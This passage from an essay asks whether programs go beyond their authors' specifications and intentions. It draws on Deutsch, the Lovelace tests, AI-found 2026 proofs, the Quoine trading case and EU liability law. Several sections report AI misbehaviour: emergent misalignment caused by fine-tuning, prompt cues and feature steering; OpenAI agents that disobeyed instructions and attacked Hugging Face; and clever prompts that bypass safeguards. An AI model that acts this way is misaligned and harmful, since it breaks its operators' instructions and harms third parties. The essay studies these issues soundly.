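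The same study weakens two of the earlier findings. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code for teaching purposes became misaligned when later prompts also mentioned education, so Betley's second control was less free of misalignment than it had seemed. Wang and colleagues had apparently realigned their model with 200 harmless examples, but fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 could still leave a model misaligned when a prompt contained cues from code.

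A prompt can also have much the same effect as a change in the weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Afonin and colleagues in which harmful examples in the prompt caused emergent misalignment without any fine-tuning. Dai, Sun and colleagues suggest a possible reason in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), where they argue that examples in a prompt act like a temporary adjustment to the weights, which the model computes as it reads the examples and which lasts only as long as the prompt is present. Fixed stored weights therefore do not rule out something like learning.

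Researchers can also change a model's answers by altering its internal activity, without changing its stored weights or the prompt. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened single features inside well-behaved models this way, up to 62 per cent of the answers were misaligned. The test would need to keep any such intervention fixed too, along with the rule for choosing among probable tokens. That choice is often random, so a fair comparison needs more than one answer to each prompt.

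The test becomes much harder to apply when a model writes its own tools or keeps a memory. Suppose the club secretary asks such a model in January to find duplicates in a membership list. It writes a short sorting program, runs it, and saves it with a note that Bob Smith and Robert Smith are the same person. In February she gives it the same list and the same request, and this time it reports the Smiths as a duplicate, even though its weights have not changed.

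One could count the note and the saved program as part of the prompt and restore them to their January state before repeating the request. This works for a single run. Over a year, however, the notes depend on what the model wrote earlier, and therefore on its weights. Changing the weights at the start also changes the later prompts, so one can no longer vary the weights while holding the prompts fixed.

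The saved program also has its own code, which neither the secretary nor the model's makers wrote. If that code uses the name sorter's method, the program will be slow on the same lists, and replacing the model's weights afterwards will not make it faster.

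## Could a program produce what no specification could state in advance?

No person wrote the sorting program that the secretary's language model saved, but somebody could easily have specified it beforehand by asking for the names in order and a list of duplicates. The physicist David Deutsch argues that some outputs can't be specified in advance, because nobody can state what an acceptable one would be without having already produced it. A program that produced such outputs would go beyond any specification its author could have written.

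### Deutsch's argument

In his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks", Deutsch asks why nobody has built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program that can create new explanations as people do. He is sure that one is possible, and in a text hosted by the Oxford Martin School he says this follows from a deep property of the laws of physics. He means that a universal computer can in principle imitate any physical system, including a brain.

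David Deutsch starts with a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Its programmer can specify every output in advance, because the formula F = 9C/5 + 32 gives the right answer for any input. He then imagines a program that has to produce a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen matter whose gravity seems to hold galaxies together. If its programmer specified the outputs by listing the acceptable explanations, any explanation the program printed from that list would not be new. A LessWrong post, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, quotes his reason: "you would already have created them yourself in order to write the specification".

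In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay from the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, Deutsch extends this to AI in general. He writes that an AGI, unlike every present-day program, has "no specifiable functionality", meaning no fixed test for whether an output is successful. His main contrast is with chess programs, where he says every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining the program's attention more narrowly to moves likely to lead to a fixed goal. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide mid-game to play the most interesting continuation instead, or invent a new game.

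On this view, ordinary AI can get better at meeting a criterion that somebody chose beforehand, but it never goes beyond that criterion. Samuel's checkers program could have improved its weights forever without once ranking an interesting loss above a win. *Knowledge creation and its risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of Deutsch's talks, says bluntly that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

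Deutsch accepts that ordinary AI can be hard to predict without running it. He thinks an AGI would have a further property: nobody could prove from its starting state what it will never think. But simple programs can have at least a mild form of this property. One example is a program that runs every possible program, a few steps at a time, and prints the text of each one that stops. No method can identify all the programs it will never print, because such a method would solve the halting problem. Yet its task is easy to specify, and it has no ideas of its own. So the argument has to rest on the claim about goals.

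### Writing a test without knowing the answer

The weak point in the dark matter example is that a specification doesn't have to be a list. Somebody can ask for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 without knowing either of them. Dividing 8,051 by the prime numbers in order finds the first factor, 83, on the 23rd attempt. A single multiplication, 83 × 97, then confirms the answer.

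Deutsch's objection to the list is about knowledge, since anyone who lists the explanations has already thought of them. The objection doesn't apply to the factoring test, because the person who writes it has not found the factors. The number 8,051 already determines its factors, but only in the logical sense in which Samuel said that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put in.

Formal proofs are a more impressive example. In the programming language Lean, people can write a mathematical proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. The checker needs the statement and the rules of logic, but its user does not need to know the proof, or even whether the statement is true, since the test can accept either a proof or a disproof. In principle, a program could find any proof that exists by checking every possible text, from shortest to longest, though for an interesting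 theorem this would take far too long.

| Task | Can somebody write the test without knowing the answer? | How to check an output |
|---|---|---|
| Convert 20 °C to Fahrenheit | Hardly, because the test is the formula that gives the answer | Apply the formula |
| Factor 8,051 | Yes | Multiply the two numbers |
| Prove or disprove an open conjecture | Yes | Run a proof checker |
| Explain dark matter | Yes, but only in vague terms | Physicists argue about it |

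A reader who discussed the 2012 essay on LessWrong under the title *Creative blocks* replied that creativity has to use some form of search. Deutsch partly agrees. In 2019 he wrote that a quest for understanding is a search problem "in the broadest sense", but that its objectives are themselves ideas that the search creates and keeps changing.

He would probably answer the factoring and proof examples by saying that no comparable checker exists for good explanations. This is partly an inference, because the 2019 essay discusses neither example. But he does state the premise, taken from the philosopher Karl Popper, that there is no criterion of truth, or even of probable truth, especially for explanations.

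This is a good answer as far as practical tests go. An explanation of dark matter should fit the speeds at which galaxies rotate, and a computer can check that. But a program could pass by printing a table of the observed speeds, which explains nothing. Its programmer could add a rule against tables, but would then have closed one loophole without knowing the next, as Krcah had when he changed the score for his jumping creatures.

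The answer is weaker as a claim about what is possible in principle. Deutsch believes that thinking is a form of computation. If so, physicists are also computing when they decide whether to accept an explanation, and "an explanation that physicists would accept after ten years of argument" describes a test, though nobody could run it in advance. He could reply that the physicists' standards would change during those ten years, so the test isn't fixed. That seems right, but it means that proofs and explanations differ in how stable and usable their tests are. It doesn't show that a program built to pass fixed tests could never produce a good explanation.

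### The Lovelace Test

Deutsch compares the output with what a specification could contain. Another approach compares it with what the designer can explain. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed such a test because they thought the Turing Test rewarded programmers for tricking people. They named theirs after Ada Lovelace, who had denied that the Analytical Engine could originate anything. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, gives its conditions. An artificial agent *a*, designed by *h*, passes if and only if:

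- *a* outputs *o*;
- *a*'s outputting *o* is the result of processes that *a* can repeat, and not of a fluke hardware error;
- *h*, or someone who knows what *h* knows and has *h*'s resources, cannot explain how *a* produced *o*.

*The Lovelace Test Responds* quotes an example from the 2001 paper that shows why the test excludes flukes. A robot on a car assembly line accidentally fixes a spare tyre to a bumper, and some designers see the result as the beginnings of a new type of car. Nobody would credit the robot with inventing it. The cause is either a hardware error or a programming bug. The rule about flukes excludes only the hardware error, since a bug can produce the same mistake every day. The test excludes the bug because the programmers could find it and explain what happened.

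According to Riedl, some critics think the test is impossible to pass because anyone with the resources to build a system could also explain its output, given enough time. They think this holds even for systems that learn, because the designer could work out what data the system would need to produce that output.

Much depends on what counts as explaining. If tracing the steps is enough, the critics are right, because Samuel could in principle have followed every change to his program's weights, and a patient engineer can recalculate everything a neural network does. If the designer must also say why the steps led to the result, the test becomes too easy to pass. The face scanner at city hall would pass, since its designer could not explain its results in terms of its neurons and weights. It would pass even on the day it failed to recognise almost everybody, because it would repeat those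 failures under the same lighting.

The result also depends on how much the designer knows. The same machine producing the same output could pass if a novice had built it and fail if an expert had. Because of the phrase "someone who knows what *h* knows", a machine can't pass just because its designer is lazy or confused, but it can still pass because its designer knows little. And if researchers learned more about neural networks, an output that once passed might now fail, much as flocking no longer counts as surprising.

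These are serious faults in a test of creativity, but they matter less if the question is whether a result went beyond what its author *knew*, since that does depend on the author.

### Riedl's version

Riedl's version of the test keeps the name but gives the designer no role. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story, and sets requirements for it in ordinary language. The agent has to produce a work of that type that meets them, and the evaluator decides whether it has. A referee can veto requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. Riedl's example is a request for a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy, and the girl has to save the world with the help of a talking cat.

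The work does not have to be beautiful, or better than an unskilled amateur could manage. To compare systems, each evaluator starts with one requirement and adds another each time until the agent fails. If *n* is the number of the first failed test and there are |*H*| evaluators, the score is

score = (sum of all the *n*) / |*H*|.

Suppose an agent first fails on the 4th test from one evaluator, the 6th from another and the 8th from a third. Riedl's formula gives 18/3 = 6, which he calls the mean number of challenges passed. But the agent passed only 3, 5 and 7 tests, a mean of 5. The formula's result is always one too high, though this does not affect comparisons between agents.

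The 2021 survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* calls the 2001 test rather abstract and criticizes Riedl's for needing a lot of human work. Riedl admits that his test has no pass mark. It is still much easier to run than the 2001 test, because nobody has to decide what the designer could have explained.

But Riedl's test answers a different question from the one Bringsjord and his colleagues asked, which was whether a machine had done something its designer could not account for. An agent passes Riedl's test by doing what somebody asked for. In 2014 no story generator could pass, while a language model of 2026 can write the story about the talking cat in seconds, and it meets its specification by doing so. The test does help with Deutsch's argument, because the evaluator specifies the story without having written it. It is halfway between a proof checker and an argument among physicists,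 since the requirements are fixed but a person has to judge whether the story meets them.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Mathematics is a good place to look for results that a program's author didn't know, because an open problem is one whose answer nobody has published. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a set of 68 conjectures from the work of Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose the 68 for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open in August 2026.

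Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It could use mathematical software and an offline library of papers, but not the internet. To succeed, it had to write a complete Lean proof or disproof. A checker called Comparator compared the submission with the original statement, confirmed that it used only permitted axioms, and ran the proof through Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each step.

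Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI, the research group that built the set, then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different arrangements. Astra solved five problems across all its attempts.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 |
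| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 |

The solutions to problems 74 and 126 clearly meet the Lovelace Test's requirement of repeatability. It is no clearer than before whether the designer could explain them. Epoch AI links to public transcripts of the model's reasoning where they exist. A transcript can explain how the model found a proof, as a mathematician's notebook does, but not why Astra's weights led to those steps.

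OpenAI's release on 6 October was much larger and much less controlled. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. An advisory group of mathematicians did not endorse the findings.

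Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 more, and that a company representative said about half the results had been released without full verification. The wrong sign was an ordinary mistake, and the argument it invalidated would hardly count as creative just because nobody had specified it.

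### What outsiders have checked since

Nobody appears to have published an independent check of the whole October release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the status page for the Erdős set, counted 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release. It links to the Lean proofs so that others can run them. Outsiders have most closely examined a few famous problems, most of which were not part of the release.

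The most thorough check concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which has consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors.

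This also settles a weaker claim from OpenAI's October manuscripts, that the same function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this claim, so it is true, but OpenAI's argument for it may still be unsound.

The usefulness of a check depends on the statement being checked and on what people think they are checking. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one.

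OpenAI also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a rigorous mathematical basis. Five outside physicists checked the Lean version against the problem and said they were satisfied that it matched. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official account of the prize problem explicitly excludes the weak sort of existence that OpenAI proved. If he is right, the proof met a specification other than the one people cared about.

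### Why this does not refute Deutsch

These results are good evidence that a program can go beyond its author's knowledge. When Astra disproved problem 74, its makers did not have the disproof, and as far as anyone knew, nobody else did. Samuel could not have stated his program's final weights in advance either, but experienced checkers players already knew how to play better than his program did.

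They are also clear cases of programs doing what people wanted. OpenAI and Epoch AI asked for solutions, and the Lean statements specified what would count as one. Only the content of the results was unforeseen, since somebody who gives a model thousands of open problems presumably expects it to solve a few.

The amount of human help varies. In the Epoch AI runs, nobody helped the model during an attempt. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that, for an earlier set of papers, the model generated the arguments, while staff prepared the manuscripts and formalised the proofs. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach and credited Claude with rapid progress near the end. That proof went beyond what either Alpöge or Anthropic knew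 at the start, but it was not the model's work alone.

None of this directly meets Deutsch's challenge, because in every case somebody had chosen the problem and a fixed test already existed. His argument was about explanations, and a proof checker does not test whether a proof explains anything. Alpöge said he was publishing "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein's guide to the proof was 265 pages long on 22 November and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists who approved the Yang–Mills result wrote "we do not claim to fully understand" its 1,147-page written proof.

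The results do challenge his view somewhat, though. A fixed goal can be so hard to reach that a program has to invent something on the way. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them probably requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that the October papers contain "clever new ideas", and he thinks people could use these ideas for many other things once they understood them. If mathematicians extract such an idea from the Riemann proof and it explains other results, a program will have contributed to a new explanation while pursuing a goal somebody else set. It is too early to say whether this will happen.

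Deutsch could answer that the program kept the idea only because it helped with the proof, just as a chess program keeps a line of play only because it helps to win. He would still want to see a program choose its own problems. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents disobeyed their instructions, but they were apparently still trying to satisfy a scorer, so the attack is not an example of a program doing this.

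It is hard to say what evidence would satisfy him. He thinks a test for disobedience is paradoxical, suspects that any testing could get in the way of creating an AGI, and expects people to recognise one when they see it. This fits his view that there is no fixed criterion, but it means no benchmark result could count strongly for or against him. On FrontierMath Erdős, for example, a model that abandoned its assigned conjecture to work on a more interesting one would run out of time and score nothing.

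## Who is responsible for a use or a behaviour the author did not intend?

When a program causes a financial loss, a court may have to decide who bears it and give reasons that lawyers can apply to later cases. The Singapore Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), after a trading program sold a digital currency at about 250 times its market price.

### A price that nobody expected to charge

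Quoine ran an exchange where people traded digital currencies such as bitcoin and ether. It also traded there, using a program that took prices from other exchanges and placed about 98 per cent of the orders that kept the market active. B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone.

Boonen's software calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It could not run without orders, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoins.

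On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own trading program, which could no longer get outside prices and stopped placing orders. By 19 April there were very few orders left. Quoine used those orders to estimate whether customers who had borrowed ether could repay it, and concluded that two might not be able to. It then automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. B2C2's software had too few orders to work with, so it was offering ether at the fallback price.

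B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins in 13 trades for 309 ether, which would normally have been worth about 12 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms made completed trades irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

Both sides accepted that the trading programs had worked as intended. None of the programs had exceeded its code, but that did not settle who should keep the bitcoins.

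### What the programmer knew

Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 could not hold them to the trades. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows this. If the other side did not know but ought to have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted, and at what time.

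Four of the five judges reasoned that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, and that no person had taken a direct part in making the contracts. They therefore asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

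The court concluded that Boonen neither knew this nor should have known it. He knew that the exchange might run out of orders but thought a sale at the fallback price was unlikely. He mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. To expect these trades, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" that began with Quoine's oversight. The majority also thought the buyers were mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract.

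Low and Mik had criticised the trial judgment, objecting that a programmer can't be expected to know about a future mistake. The court answered that the programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake. It also extended the relevant period up to the moment of the contract, so if somebody at B2C2 had noticed the problem on 18 April and left the software running to profit from it, that person's knowledge would have counted.

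The majority's reasoning suits B2C2's software because Boonen had chosen the number 10 himself. It would suit many other deterministic programs less well. The court took "deterministic" to mean also that a program cannot develop its own responses, but Samuel's checkers program was deterministic when it played against itself and still developed its own weights. Asking what the programmer had in mind works much better for a number that somebody typed than for one that training produced. For a learning system, the later part of the period the court considered may matter more, because the person running the system can then see what it has started to do.

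### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, thought the majority's test was artificial because it required Boonen to have known in advance that any sale at his fallback price would result from a mistake. Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened. Boonen had answered that question himself when he emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

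Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who trade through them do not accept every result unconditionally. He would have let Quoine undo the trades because the error was obvious and B2C2 had not shown that undoing them would harm it or anyone else.

Mance's test is better at identifying a mistake, since a price 250 times too high is hard to explain any other way. But it makes automated trades less certain, because they might be undone once a person looks at them. B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoins on nine other exchanges before Quoine cancelled the trades, though nobody relied on those sales in court. Mance accepted that a judge could refuse to undo a trade if an innocent buyer would suffer, and in a faster market there might often be such a buyer.

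The majority's test is better for deciding whether B2C2 did anything wrong, because Boonen could not have acted on information he did not receive until the next morning.

### Purpose and misuse in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 tries to assign many responsibilities before anything goes wrong. It gives the heaviest duties to the provider, usually the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and lighter ones to the deployer, an organisation that uses the system. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, which includes these four definitions:

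- **Intended purpose** is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation.
- **Reasonably foreseeable misuse** is any use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems.
- **Substantial modification** is a change after the system goes on sale or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment. The change must also affect whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.
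- **A general-purpose AI model** is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider sells it, and that other companies can build into their own products.

The first definition concerns what the provider has written down, so in practice it is closer to a specification than to the author's private intention. A provider therefore cannot advertise a system for one job and later claim to have meant it for another.

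"Misuse" has a broader meaning in the Act than in ordinary speech. The name sorter is almost certainly not an AI system under the Act, but if it were, the club secretary's harmless search for duplicates would count as misuse because the author had described the program as a way to print a directory.

The third definition partly addresses systems that change while people use them. Changes that result from learning are not a substantial modification if the provider planned for that learning in its first assessment, but they may be if the system starts doing something outside that plan.

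### Becoming a provider without writing any code

The Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment, credit checks and education. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, written before the 2026 amendment, explains that anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose automatically becomes its provider.

In one hypothetical example, Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its assistant Copilot to filter job applications, but somebody at another company uses it to screen CVs anyway. Copilot's code and weights are unchanged, but the company has given it a new purpose and could take on a provider's duties, such as showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" because a company might become a provider without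 realising it.

This is repurposing, and the law makes whoever chose the new purpose responsible for it. The rule is sensible, since Microsoft cannot test Copilot on another company's job applicants. But it also gives providers a reason to forbid every risky use in their terms, even uses they expect from customers. The definition of foreseeable misuse limits this tactic, because a use can be foreseeable even if the terms forbid it.

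The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk recruitment systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems already in use by then come under the Act only if somebody significantly changes their *design* afterwards. It is unclear how this fits with a rule about changes of *purpose*. A company that starts screening CVs with an ordinary assistant in November 2027 could argue that it has an older system whose design nobody has changed.

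### A ban that depends on foreseeable results

The 2026 amendment also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The ban uses different tests for a system's suppliers and its deployers, the people who use it. A supplier breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to produce such material. A supplier also breaks it if the system lacks adequate safeguards and its design, training or abilities make producing such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of producing such material.

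A company that sells an image generator for making birthday cards can therefore break the law even if it didn't intend anyone to make such images. It cannot simply answer that the customer chose the purpose, or that the system did something nobody had programmed it to do.

### Products that change after sale

A separate law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation for people harmed by defective products and replaces rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive takes better account of products with digital features and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

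The directive began as a 2022 proposal, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022) reproduces. Under the proposal, a product was defective if it did not provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts were to consider its instructions, its "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse", and the effect of any ability to continue learning after deployment. According to the guide *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, the adopted version of the last factor covers a product's ability to learn continuously *or* to obtain new features.

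Suppose a company sells a delivery robot that learns quicker routes from experience. After six months it starts to cut across a playground and injures a child. The company would have a weak defence in saying that the robot did not do this when it left the factory, because the robot could already learn new routes then, and the public can reasonably expect it not to learn dangerous ones. The test concerns the public's expectations, even if the route surprised every engineer at the company.

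The guide also says that liability normally ends ten years after the product, or a modified version of it, goes on the market. If another company rebuilds the robot and sells it in 2033, the ten years for the rebuilt version end in 2043, even if the original went on sale in 2027. The law can therefore treat a changed product as a new one, much as a program with new code around it may count as a new program.

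### What the rules have in common

Under these rules, responsibility depends mostly on what somebody could reasonably have foreseen and on who made the relevant change. It does not depend on whether the program exceeded its programming. The rules differ in whose knowledge or expectations they use.

| Rule | Whose knowledge or expectations matter | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
| *Quoine*, majority | The programmer, or whoever runs the program | Whether only a mistaken buyer would accept the price |
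| *Quoine*, dissent | A reasonable trader who knows what happened | Whether the trade could be anything but an error |
| AI Act, substantial modification | The provider at its first assessment | How the system will change |
| Product liability proposal | The public at large | How safe the product should be |

The person who could have foreseen a problem may not be the person who chose the use. Suppose a hospital uses the name sorter to print a list of patients during a fire, and it takes several minutes because the names are already in order. The author could reasonably have foreseen that someone would give the program a sorted list, but the hospital chose to use a directory program in an emergency, when a short delay could be dangerous. A court could hold both responsible, and it would not help either of them that the program had followed its code.

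Foreseeability is also easier to apply than weak emergence or the Lovelace Test, because a judge can ask what competent programmers usually check, and nobody has to prove that no shortcut exists or explain why a network's weights produced a result. But whether an event was foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes it. Boonen could foresee that the exchange might run out of orders, but not that a forgotten password change would cause it.

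### When almost every use is foreseeable

This problem is worse for a general-purpose system. The provider of a language model knows that people will use it for letters, homework, medical questions and fraud, though it may intend none of these in particular. Whether the provider has foreseen a use depends on how specific the foresight must be, because it has foreseen nearly every general type of use but almost no particular use, such as one company's screening of CVs for one job.

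The Act partly addresses this problem by defining general-purpose models according to what they can do, not their purpose. Under the ban on intimate images, it also matters how easily users can get the result and what the provider did to prevent it. These factors are more useful than foreseeability alone. The provider is probably responsible if one plain request produces a forbidden image, but someone who first has to retrain the model on a private collection of photographs has made a significant technical modification.

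Many cases will fall between these. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* notes that users can get responses the provider did not intend by writing clever prompts, which may bypass the provider's safeguards. Suppose such a prompt works once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who runs it 1,000 times still has a chance of 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent, of succeeding at least once. It is unclear from the definition whether that makes the result "reproducible".

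AI agents raise a different difficulty, because the rule about changing a system's purpose is written for cases where somebody changes it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no user had given them that purpose, so under such a rule there would have been no new provider to hold responsible. What the company running the agents could have foreseen would still matter. The European Commission says that the Act's existing definitions are sufficient to cover agents, and foreseeable misuse already includes interaction with other AI systems.
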